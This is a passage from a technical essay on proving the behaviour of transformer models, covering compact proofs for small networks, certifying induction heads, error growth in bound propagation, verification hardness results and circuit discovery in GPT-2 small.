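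The resulting bounds are loose. The boxes overestimate the curve in some places and underestimate it in others, and these errors mostly cancel. Gross doesn't know why the errors from the network's boxes cancel so well, so the proof has to allow for them adding up. It loses the signs of the errors, as in the four-matrix product, but here in a non-linear layer.

The group-operation proofs also have two parts. The first uses symmetry to prove that a network with idealised weights always gives the right answer. The second uses a series of matrix inequalities to bound how far the trained network departs from the ideal. This second part is tedious, but Gross said the techniques developed for the largest-number task carried over exactly to both projects. He expects them to apply wherever a network multiplies matrices and turns logits into probabilities.

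The symmetry arguments are much less certain to carry over. Filan pointed out that group theory is the study of symmetry, so these tasks must have plenty of it, while language may not. Gross replied that the symmetries consist of the network ignoring some differences and treating some inputs alike, which should also happen with synonyms. That is plausible, but synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every context, and each exception would add to the error or need a separate case.

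### Rare failures and unusual inputs

Filan objected that a bound on average accuracy is of little use to someone worried about a model that behaves terribly once in a million times. Gross answered that the proofs average only at the last step. They split the inputs into groups, bound the worst behaviour in each group, and then add up the results, weighted by group. One can give a dangerous group far more weight, or ask how many inputs fail instead of what share, without changing the rest of the proof. Gross expects this to hold generally because, in his experience, proofs about networks start by splitting the inputs into cases.

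To cover inputs unlike the training data, a proof must apply to a larger set of inputs. Gross and colleagues note that one need not know which inputs a model will receive in use, as long as the set is broad enough to include them. Their proofs cover all sequences of four numbers, although training used fewer than one in forty of them. Because the proofs bound each group of sequences separately, they also give a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences.

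The reply is sound, but a bound on average accuracy may give little information about the worst case. At 95.31 per cent, the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, and the models fail on about 13,000 of these on average. If an adversary chose only uncovered inputs, the proven accuracy would be zero. For sequences of four numbers, one could run the model on all the uncovered inputs, which would take a twentieth of the computation of the exhaustive check. For sequences of twenty, the uncovered 11.6 per cent amounts to more than 10^35 inputs. A proof that no input fails would need a bound of 100 per cent, which is impossible for most of these models because they do fail on some inputs.

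Certifying a model on a larger input set also requires a definition of success that applies to every input. The method works with any formally defined score. "Output the largest number" and "predict the token that followed the current token last time" are easy to define formally, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether advice is harmful.

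## Certifying an induction head: what the second layer adds

The model that finds the largest number has a single head, so its certificates did not have to account for one head reading what another has written. In his February 2024 talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross listed two-layer models, and normalisation in models with more than one layer, under limitations and future work. The slides for his Topos Institute talk that October, and those he and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS, describe the more general problem of suppressing an exponential in the number of layers. Both sets of slides suggest fine-tuning, heuristic arguments or sampling as possible remedies for noise, but for the exponential they suggest only a toy model, induction heads.

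Nobody appears to have published a proof that a trained induction head works on all inputs of a given length.

### What the nearest published proofs cover

Some proofs about induction heads show only that suitable weights exist. The construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, for example, multiplies the attention scores by a constant that tends to infinity, so in the limit all the attention goes to exact matches. A trained model has finite scores, so a certificate must account for the attention that goes elsewhere. Gross and colleagues also cite a proof by Nichani and colleagues that gradient descent creates induction heads in a much simplified two-layer model. A certificate instead concerns one fixed set of weights.

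The closest work on a trained model tests whether a head's attention remains stable when the input changes slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets every number in the input embeddings vary by up to a small radius and bounds the attention weights over all these variations. It tightens the bounds by using the fact that the weights add up to one. Suppose the separate bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. These bounds alone don't prove that the first weight is the largest, because the first two could both be 0.5. But the first and third together take at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first must be the largest.

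The bounds were applied to a two-layer transformer with 1,218 parameters, trained to perfect accuracy on an induction task. Removing either of its two heads did not reduce accuracy. At a radius of 0.02, the bounds proved that the most-attended position could not change for 97 per cent of cases in one head and 72 per cent in the other. The less stable head was more useful because its attention followed the content of the input. Across 20 training runs, a pruning rule that kept the less stable head averaged 84.5 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5 per cent for a rule based on gradients. Proving that a head's attention is stable therefore does not prove that the head does induction, which requires the attention to move when the tokens change.

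Zhang and colleagues don't consider changes of whole tokens, so their results don't cover all the texts a model might receive. Beyond the first layer, their reported results also rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor. This is weaker than a proven bound, although they searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none. In GPT-2, the share of cases they could certify fell from 70 per cent in the first layer to 48 per cent in the second, although attacks suggested that up to 78 per cent of the second-layer cases were stable. They say the natural next step is to certify circuits of heads that feed into each other.

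Other recent work avoids the difficulty by narrowing the claim. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds a single head's direct contribution to a difference between two logits. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit that runs through an MLP and a later attention head in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. However, Somani had replaced the head's attention pattern with a short symbolic program, and checked only a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, one at a time, so the number of possible texts didn't matter.

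### How the cases multiply

Gross and colleagues explain in *Compact proofs of model performance* (2024), the blog post accompanying their paper, that a shorter proof has to reason about fewer distinct cases. The illustrative calculation below counts the cases for the induction circuit and is not a published result.

Suppose that every head attends to exactly one position. After the first layer, the residual stream at a position depends on the token there and on one more token for each of the H heads, which makes 1 + H tokens. A second-layer head adds a stream from another position, which also depends on 1 + H tokens. After l layers, a position can therefore depend on (1 + H)^l tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a table with one entry for every combination has V^((1+H)^l) entries. With one head per layer, it grows as follows:

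| After layer | Tokens involved | Entries for V = 50 | Entries for V = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 million | 6.25 × 10^18 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 3.9 × 10^37 |

The number of tokens involved grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the number of cases grows even faster. The growth stops only when the table includes the whole text, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows at most V^n texts of n tokens. For ten tokens and V = 50, that limit is about 10^17, and the table reaches it in the fourth layer. By then, the case analysis amounts to checking every possible text. With twelve heads per layer, even one layer can involve 13 tokens, so the table for a ten-token text can reach the limit in the first layer.

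It is unclear from the slides which exponential Gross means. The growth in cases and the growth in paths are both natural readings. The table takes the attended positions as given, but which position a head attends to depends on all the keys it compares, and so potentially on the whole text.

### Replacing one large table with several small ones

If the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position, the second-layer head's attention score depends on four tokens: the current token, its predecessor, the token at the position being compared, and that token's predecessor. The score is a sum of four terms that each depend on only two of these tokens, so four V-by-V tables are enough to compute it. For V = 50, these tables have 10,000 entries in total, while a single table covering all four tokens would have V^4, or 6.25 million.

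This first saving depends only on the fact that layers add their outputs to the stream, and requires no knowledge of what the heads do. Understanding the mechanism helps with the next step, finding the worst possible sum of the four terms. Trying all combinations of four tokens would bring back the 6.25 million cases. According to the induction account, however, the head's keys matter only through the record of the predecessor, so one of the four tables decides where the head attends. A proof can examine this matching table closely and make a crude allowance for the other three.

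For a model with one head per layer, the certificate would go through these steps:

1. Bound the leakage of the previous-token head, which is the largest share of its attention that can go anywhere except the preceding token.
2. In each row of the matching table, compare the entry for the matching token with the largest other entry.
3. For each of the other three tables, find how much the entries in a row can differ, and subtract the total from the lead found in step 2.
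4. Convert the remaining lead into a minimum share of attention on the right position.
5. Use the copying table, which is the OV circuit of the induction head, to convert this share into a lead for the right token's logit. Subtract the most that the model's other routes to the output could contribute to a wrong token.

In principle, an induction head needs only two V-by-V tables, one for matching and one for copying. But the full certificate also needs the table of first-layer scores, the other three tables of second-layer scores, and three more for the other routes to the logits. That makes nine tables, or 22,500 entries for V = 50, plus whatever the position terms add.

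The small tables are enough even if a head spreads its attention over many positions. Attention weights add up to one, so the head's output is a weighted average of the outputs it would produce for each token alone. The effect on a later score is the same weighted average of table entries, so it can't exceed the largest entry. The certificate can therefore bound the effect of any mixture of tokens without listing the mixtures.

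### From leakage to a proven prediction

Consider again the text A B C D E F G H A with a start token in front, which makes ten positions. The match score is 6, as in the earlier example. Let ε be the leakage, so that at every position the previous-token head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the preceding token. Four assumptions keep the calculation simple:

- The current token, A, has occurred exactly once before.
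- Only the matching term affects where the induction head attends.
- A full match scores 6 and a mismatch scores 0.
- The induction head copies the attended token exactly.

At the position of B, the record contains at least 1 − ε of A, so the score is at least 6(1 − ε). At every other position, the preceding token is something other than A. A can enter the record there only through leakage, so the score is at most 6ε. The gap between the right position and any other is therefore at least

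6(1 − ε) − 6ε = 6(1 − 2ε)

With nine other positions, the induction head's attention on B is at least exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + 9). This holds for every text of ten positions that meets the assumptions. The last column of the table gives the actual attention in the example text if all leaked attention stays on the current token:

| Leakage ε | Guaranteed gap | Proven attention on B | Attention in the example |
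|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The proof has to allow for a partial record of A at all nine other positions, although in the example only the two As have one. This assumption weakens the bound only slightly when the leakage is small. At a leakage of 0.5, the bound is 0.10, which is what the right position would get if the head attended to all ten equally, so the proof can't show that the head attends more to the right position than to any other.

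To get from attention to prediction, suppose the head copies with a factor of 10, as before, the share of attention on B is at least α, and all the rest falls on copies of a single wrong token. Then B leads that token by at least 10(2α − 1), which is 8.6 at a leakage of 0.1 and only 1.0 at 0.3. The proof works only if α is above one half, which requires a leakage below about 0.32.

A stronger second layer can make up for a moderately unreliable first layer, but only while the proven leakage stays below 0.5. With 2,048 positions, proving that B gets half the attention would take a match score of 7.6 with no leakage, 9.5 with leakage of 0.1, and 19 with leakage of 0.3. At 0.5, no match score is high enough, because scaling up the scores raises the scores of false matches as much as that of the true one.

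### What a trained model adds

The certificate covers only texts in which the current token has occurred exactly once before. In random texts of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50, the last token has occurred before in about 15 per cent of texts, and in 93 per cent of those it has occurred only once. A proof about random text could count the other 7 per cent as failures with little effect on its accuracy bound. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance*, a forum post, takes a similar approach to the largest-number task for a model with one layer and one head. It proves high accuracy on a "typical set" of inputs and then bounds how many inputs belong to that set. Ordinary language repeats common words constantly, so a proof about it would leave out many more texts.

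Including sequences in which A has been followed by different tokens means deciding what the right answer is. If A has been followed once by B and once by D, the scores at B and D can differ by up to 6ε in either direction, where ε is the leakage. For a leakage of 0.1, that is 0.6. The same kind of argument can still show that B and D together receive most of the attention. To prove that the head attends more to the more recent of the two, the model would also need a positional bias that favors recent positions by more than 0.6 in the scores.

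The proofs for the largest-number task could treat the position terms as noise, but a previous-token head depends on them. To keep the leakage at 0.1 with ten positions, the head's score for the preceding position must exceed its score for every other position by about 4.4. With 2,048 positions, this gap must be about 9.8. The gap must hold for every combination of tokens, so any preference for particular tokens reduces the gap that can be guaranteed. The causal scrubbing experiments showed that a trained previous-token head can make exceptions for certain tokens. If the leakage exceeds one half for even a few such tokens, a certificate that uses a single worst-case value of ε is useless, and the proof would have to handle those tokens separately.

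In the first layer, the normalisation factor at a position depends only on the token there and perhaps its position, so an analyst can build it into the tables. In the second layer, it also depends on the output of the first-layer heads, which is probably why Gross singled out normalisation in models with more than one layer. Suppose this factor can multiply a key by anything from 0.8 to 1.25. At a leakage of 0.1, the guaranteed score at the right position then falls from 5.4 to 4.3, the highest possible score elsewhere rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the proven attention falls from 0.93 to 0.80.

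**Overlapping subspaces.** Tokens share the dimensions of the stream, so mismatches produce the stray scores described earlier, typically about 0.2 at a width of 768. But a certificate must use the largest stray score in the table, which would be about 1.3 if the 2.5 billion entries behaved like independent random draws. At a leakage of 0.1, that lowers the gap from 4.8 to 3.5 and the proven attention to 0.79. The loss is tolerable if someone multiplies out the whole matching table. Deriving a bound from the separate weight matrices would take less computation, but the bound would suffer from the same structureless noise that spoiled the shortest proofs for one layer.

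Trained models also copy less cleanly than the example assumes. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, a forum post, examines a two-layer attention-only model with a stream of 256 dimensions and 32 dimensions per head. The test text was a random pair A B, followed by ten random tokens and a second A. Compared with a shuffled version of the same text, this raised the odds of B quite strongly for almost every token, though the size of the effect varied greatly from one token to the next. Tokens whose output vectors were close to B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B on the logarithmic scale.

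Both findings matter more for a proof than for an average, because the weakest token sets a bound that has to hold for all tokens, and the lead over B's nearest neighbour can be much smaller than the lead over a random token. A proof could treat weak tokens separately and count some as failures, as Gross and colleagues did with numbers in the one-layer task. But these were quick measurements of the whole model's output, so they don't show how much of the variation comes from the induction heads.

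The same post considers a different account of how a small stream could hold both tokens. The previous-token head might subtract A at the position of B, leaving B − A. The induction head would then copy B − A to the final position, where adding it to the current token A would give B. Neither this account nor one in which the tokens occupy separate subspaces fit the measurements well. If something like the subtraction happened, the direct path from the current token to the output would be part of the mechanism. A certificate that treated this path as error would then give a poor bound, even if the model were always right.

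With twelve heads in the first layer, a second-layer attention score has 169 terms, and the induction account uses one of them. At a leakage of 0.1 and ten positions, that term produces a gap of 4.8, and a gap of 2.2 is enough to put half the head's attention on the right position. The other 168 terms can therefore reduce the gap by at most 2.6 in total. If the proof bounds them separately, each may vary by less than 0.016 on average. Adding terms together before bounding them would give a tighter bound, because some cancel, but it takes more computation.

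In a trained model, some of these terms are not small. The causal scrubbing experiments showed that induction heads also use other first-layer heads in their queries, and that this helps the model. A certificate based on the two-head account would have to assume that the neglected terms do as much harm as possible. Including more terms in the mechanism would tighten the bound, but each one adds a table and more combinations to check.

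### Repeating the argument at a third layer

A third-layer head can avoid a table with V^8 entries only if it can treat the second layer's output as a single token plus a bounded error. An induction head's output has this form, since it copies one token's identity. Suppose a text contains A B, later B C, and finally A. The second layer finds B and writes it at the last position. A third-layer head can use that B as its query, compare it with each position's record of the preceding token, and find C. Its matching table again has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, however many tokens influenced the choice of B. If every further layer worked like this, the number of important tables would grow only linearly with the number of layers.

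If a layer turned a pair of tokens into something new, as an MLP can, the small tables would not be enough. The next layer's table would need a row for each of the V² pairs, and a layer that combined two such pairs would need V⁴ rows. To keep the tables small, the proof would have to show that many pairs are interchangeable, so that a few categories could replace them.

The third layer also needs a guarantee about the second layer's output at every position it reads. The previous-token head has a clear target at every position after the start token, but the induction head has one only where the current token has occurred before. At other positions, the induction heads in the small models described earlier attended to the start token. A proof would have to establish this too, by showing that the start token scores higher than every mismatch and lower than every match. Otherwise the second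 layer might write a mixture of earlier tokens at those positions, and the third layer could treat it as the result of a successful lookup. In the A B, B C example, the third-layer head reads the second layer's output only in its query, so the guarantee has to hold only at the last position. The pointer-doubling solution to longer chains also reads that output at earlier positions, so it would need the guarantee there too.

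Finally, the terms outside the mechanism would have to stay small even as their number grows. A third-layer attention score has 16 terms with one head per layer and 28,561 with twelve. A proof that bounds each term separately again takes exponential compute, even if every table on the main route has only V² entries. To avoid this, the proof needs a single bound on everything else in the stream, including the errors that the first two layers pass on.

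## Carrying error bounds through many layers

The certificate for an induction head relies on knowing what each head does. Most tools for verifying neural networks don't use such knowledge. They take a set of inputs, usually all small changes to one given input, and compute bounds on every intermediate number, layer by layer. If the output bounds guarantee that the right answer always scores highest, the tool certifies the network for that set. Gross summed up the earlier state of the art to Filan as interval propagation and case analysis. In deep networks, the intervals can widen exponentially and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

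### Why intervals become too wide

Interval bound propagation records a lower and an upper bound on the value of each neuron. Suppose two neurons have values a and b, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The next layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, which both lie between −2 and 2. The layer after that computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which are a and b again. But interval arithmetic puts (u + v)/2 between −2 and 2, because it allows u and v to be 2 at the same time. In fact, u is 2 only if a and b are both 1, and then v is 0.

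Together these two layers leave their input unchanged, but they double the width of the interval. Six such pairs, or twelve layers, would widen it 64-fold. One could multiply these layers together and see that they cancel, but a non-linear step between them would generally prevent that.

### How errors compound

A similar problem arises when a proof replaces parts of a model with approximations and has to bound the resulting error. Suppose the true residual stream before layer l differs from the approximate one by at most e_l. Let K_l be how much the layer can amplify a difference in its input, and d_l the most by which the approximation of the layer differs from the layer itself on the same input. The error after the layer is then at most

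e_(l+1) ≤ (1 + K_l) e_l + d_l

The 1 in the factor (1 + K_l) comes from the residual stream, which carries the existing error e_l forward unchanged. That error also changes the layer's output, which adds at most K_l e_l, and approximating the layer adds at most d_l.

If every K_l is 1, an initial error can double at each layer and grow 4,096-fold over twelve layers. If there is no initial error but each layer adds d, the bound reaches 4,095d. Expanding the product (1 + K_1)(1 + K_2)… gives one term for each set of layers an error could pass through, so this growth reflects the growth in the number of paths. If every K_l is 0.1, the error can grow about threefold over twelve layers and about 9,400-fold over 96. If the K_l sum to at most one, the growth stays below threefold at any depth.

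Softmax itself amplifies errors very little. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves a limit on how much attention can move between positions, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of positions. If every score changes by at most 0.1, at most 0.05 of the attention moves.

Attention scores are more sensitive, because each is the product of a query and a key. The same paper tested GPT-2 small, allowing each normalised token vector a head reads to change by up to 1 per cent of its length. In a typical head, the certified upper bound on the least certain attention weight was about 14 times its lower bound.

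Typical errors grow more slowly than the recursion allows. K_l measures the layer's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, and an error seldom points exactly that way. The error the layer adds also seldom points in the same direction as the error already in the stream. If the two are perpendicular, as unrelated vectors in a large space nearly are, their squared lengths add. Even with K = 1, the error then grows by a factor of √2 per layer instead of 2, or 64-fold over twelve layers instead of 4,096-fold.

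As with the four-matrix noise in the largest-number model, a proof can't assume such cancellation without showing that it occurs on every input. One can estimate the average growth instead, but the resulting bound isn't guaranteed to hold for every input.

### Bounds that keep track of correlations

One remedy is to record how each number depends on the input, as well as its range. Linear bound propagation keeps two linear functions of the input for each neuron, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. In the two-neuron example, it would record u as a + b and v as a − b, so (u + v)/2 comes out as exactly a.

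A zonotope achieves the same by writing each number as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, so numbers that share a symbol vary together. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies a polynomial version of this idea to softmax, expressing all the outputs in the same symbols so that a bound on the difference between two outputs accounts for their dependence.

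Non-linear steps still make the bounds looser. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above the function is x/2 + 1/2. At an input of 0, this line allows an output as high as 0.5, although the true output is 0. A zonotope represents this uncertainty with a new symbol, so the number of symbols grows from layer to layer unless the tool merges some and loses the correlations they recorded.

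Attention also multiplies varying numbers together. If a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1, their product has two linear upper limits:

qk ≤ 1 + q − k  and  qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the first limit is 3 and the second is −1, the exact value. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first is −1, again the exact value, and the second is 3. Using the smaller limit at each point would be tighter than using either alone. But Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that this would make the number of limits to carry forward grow exponentially. Instead, they use a weighted average of the two limits for each product and adjust the weights to improve the final bound.

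*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the exact worst case for softmax when the value at each position is fixed and only a range is known for each score. With ten positions, there are 1,024 ways to set every score to the top or bottom of its range. Only 11 of them can be the worst case, because the worst case always sets the scores of the positions with the highest values to the top of their ranges and the rest to the bottom. The paper also proves that no valid method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone.

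Even this bound can be loose when a token affects both how much attention it gets and what the head copies from it. Suppose a head chooses between two positions. One has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score x and value 1 − x/2, where x lies between −1 and 1. The head's output never exceeds 0.5, but combining the highest possible attention, 0.73, with the highest possible value, 1.5, gives a bound of 1.10.

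The conic certification paper shows that any method that bounds one operation at a time adds up the operations' worst cases, even if they can't occur together, when it bounds the part of an error that grows with the square of the input change. Normalisation is an extreme example. If the total length of a change is limited, one of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small can move by the full amount only if the others don't move. Bounding the coordinates separately lets them all move that far at once, which overestimates this part of the variance 767-fold. Better linear bounds for each operation can't remove this overestimate.

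The paper's own method handles the attention weights and the token changes in one optimisation problem. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN, an established linear-bound method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But the median time for one head on one prompt rose from 22 seconds with five tokens to 382 seconds with thirteen. The method also certifies each head separately, so covering a whole network would still require passing its bounds through something like the recursion above.

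### Splitting on the sign of each ReLU

Another remedy is to divide the inputs into cases in which the network is simpler. A ReLU is approximated when its input could be either positive or negative, but in a case where the input's sign is fixed, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation.

A set of m undecided units can have up to 2^m combinations of signs. Thirty such units, about 1 per cent of one MLP layer of GPT-2 small at a single position, can give about a billion cases. Thirty in each of the model's twelve layers can give more than 10^108.

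Practical tools usually avoid most of these cases by splitting one unit at a time, recomputing the bounds and dropping any case that the new bounds settle. Tighter relaxations therefore also reduce the number of splits. Splitting can help with attention too, by dividing the range of a score in half. In the tests on GPT-2 small, with five tokens each free to move by 1 per cent, 24 rounds of bounding per head reduced the median remaining uncertainty from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent of the head's output range.

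Knowing the mechanism can make such splitting unnecessary, as in the modular-addition proof, which treats all the neurons together.

### Certified transformers by number of layers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first algorithm for verifying transformers with self-attention. The algorithm uses linear bounds to find a radius within which chosen word vectors can move without changing the model's answer. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published a zonotope method that aimed to be faster and more precise.

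Liu and colleagues tested their refinement on models with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and a width of 512, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The models classified film or business reviews as positive or negative. In each of 1,400 tasks, a single word's vector could change by a limited total amount, summed over its coordinates.

With one layer, their method certified radii similar to or slightly larger than those of Shi and colleagues, who always use the first of the two limits on a product. With six layers, the radius was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. This suggests that the older bounds get looser with depth. At a fixed radius on a three-layer model, however, the refinement raised the proven margin by less than 0.5 per cent on average, or 1.6 per cent when combined with a tighter softmax bound.

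The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certifiable radius on the film reviews. The middle method picks one of the two limits by a simple rule, and the last one optimises the weights.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | Simple rule | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 |
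| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 |

Each of these certificates covers only small changes to one word of one text, which is far less than a proof about all texts of a given length would cover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. Their models also omit the variance step in normalisation, which avoids one source of loose bounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that their softmax bound considerably raised the share of inputs they could certify for other attention models, which classify small images.

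### What the hardness results rule out

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range makes the output meet a given condition. Checking a proposed input is easy, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle the question for every network in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative within the given range, because these two cases can represent the true and false values of variables in a logical formula.

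*Conic Certification* proves that certifying attention is NP-hard even with one head, two tokens and no ReLUs, if each coordinate of both vectors can vary within a range. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key.

If each token instead comes from a fixed list, finding the worst case for a single head is easy. Let s_j be the score at position j and h_j the amount that the head would contribute to a chosen output if it attended only there. The head's actual contribution exceeds a limit λ exactly when

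Σ_j e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

For a given query token, each term depends on the token at one position, so one can choose the worst token for each position separately. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, this requires checking 22,500 combinations of a query token and a token at one other position, instead of about 10^17 texts. The shortcut doesn't work in this form in a second layer, because a single token can affect the residual stream at several positions, so the choices are no longer independent.

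A stronger hardness result applies to texts of any length. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) proved that transformers whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring position can describe some sets of texts exponentially more compactly than recurrent networks or linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating rules about sequences. They can be doubly exponentially more compact than finite automata, which read a text using a fixed number of states. These results hold even when the transformers use a fixed number of bits per value.

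The proof uses transformers that check whether a text is a correctly filled grid. Each cell carries a binary number for its column. To compare a cell with the one above it, a head attends to the most recent earlier cell with the same number, much as an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token. This lets a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n reject every grid with fewer than 2^(2^n) rows. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 rows.

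Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is therefore EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the model.

This result has little bearing on certifying an induction head on texts of a fixed length, where an exhaustive check is always possible in principle. The proof also relies on models that contain enormous counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters.

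Hardness theorems rule out efficient methods that work for every network, including networks built to encode puzzles, but a certificate has to work for only one network, however long it takes to find. The largest-number model already has a short certificate. Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He expects networks that generalise to allow shorter proofs, because they don't treat every input as a special case. This is a reason to look for short proofs but doesn't guarantee that they exist, since a network can generalise well and still contain noise that takes a long proof to show is harmless.

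A known mechanism can also stop errors from growing. In the earlier induction example, a large enough gap between attention scores kept most of the attention on the right position despite leakage in the first layer. General-purpose bounds rarely establish such gaps. In the tests on GPT-2 small, one position provably dominated in only two of 6,480 combinations of head, prompt, position and size of change. Those tests let every token vector move in any direction, including many that no real text would produce, so they may understate how often one position dominates on real text.

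## Finding circuits in GPT-2 small by edges instead of paths

Researchers who only want to describe how a model performs a task can measure effects on sample inputs instead of proving bounds for all inputs. Even so, GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of 12 heads each, has trillions of paths, too many to test one by one. Researchers have found circuits in it by testing the connections between pairs of components instead, since there are only about 32,000 of these.

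### Patching a component and patching a route

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two in 99.3 per cent of cases.

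Activation patching, the form of ablation that replaces a component's output with its value on another input, tests whether the component matters for the task. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. If the logit difference falls, the component was carrying information that the model uses. The test doesn't show how that information reached the output, because the component could have acted through any later component.

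Path patching narrows this down to the route from one head, the sender, to one receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the altered one, and save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run it on the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the altered sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save what the receiver now reads.
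3. Run the original sentence once more with this value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

Since the other heads don't change in step 2, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. A single connection can therefore still include many paths. There are 11 MLPs between a head in the first layer and one in the last, and a path can go through or skip each of them, which gives 2^11 = 2,048 paths.

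### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and patched each head in turn. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Those heads became the next receivers, and so on back towards the input:

| Receiver | Heads that affect it | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 name movers, 2 negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, or lower it |
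| Queries of the name movers | 4 S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 2 duplicate-token heads, 2 induction heads | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2 previous-token heads | Record "John" at the position after it |

Tracing the inputs to the keys of the S-inhibition heads revealed one more duplicate-token head and two more induction heads, all with less clear attention patterns. The circuit also has eight backup heads, which take over when an experimenter removes the name movers, bringing the total to 26 heads in seven classes.

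Each round tests at most 144 heads, so ten rounds need at most 1,440 tests. The search stays small because it looks only for heads that feed something already known to matter, so it never examines a route whose last step seems unimportant on its own.

Like the induction heads described earlier, the ones in this circuit use the previous-token heads' record to attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". On repeated random tokens, the two main ones also copy what they attend to, but here the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". When Wang and colleagues changed only the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent of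 that effect. They did not work out how the heads encode positions.

The researchers tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The logit difference was then 87 per cent of the full model's, a measure they call faithfulness. They left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit explains how heads move information but not what the MLPs contribute. The model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

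If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the other name should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

### Counting edges

An edge runs from the output of one component to an input of a later one. In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and each input can read from the embedding and from the 12 heads and one MLP of every earlier layer. That makes 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491.

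Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges but squares the number of paths. Counted the same way, a model of GPT-3's shape has about 128 million edges.

A list of edges is shorter than a list of paths because it represents every path the edges can form, but this also makes it less precise. Suppose that only the paths A→B→C and D→B→E matter. A circuit that contains their four edges also contains A→B→E and D→B→C, so no choice of edges can keep the first two paths without the other two.

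### Testing every edge in turn

Wang and colleagues searched by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the whole model and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each edge carries with the value from an altered input. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next one.

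Each edge therefore needs one test, a forward pass over the sample of prompts. In the published algorithm, the number of passes grows with the number of edges, and so roughly with the square of the number of components, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) says it grows exponentially with the number of components. But 32,000 forward passes is still a lot for one task in a small model, and a model of GPT-3's shape would need 128 million, each taking far more compute.

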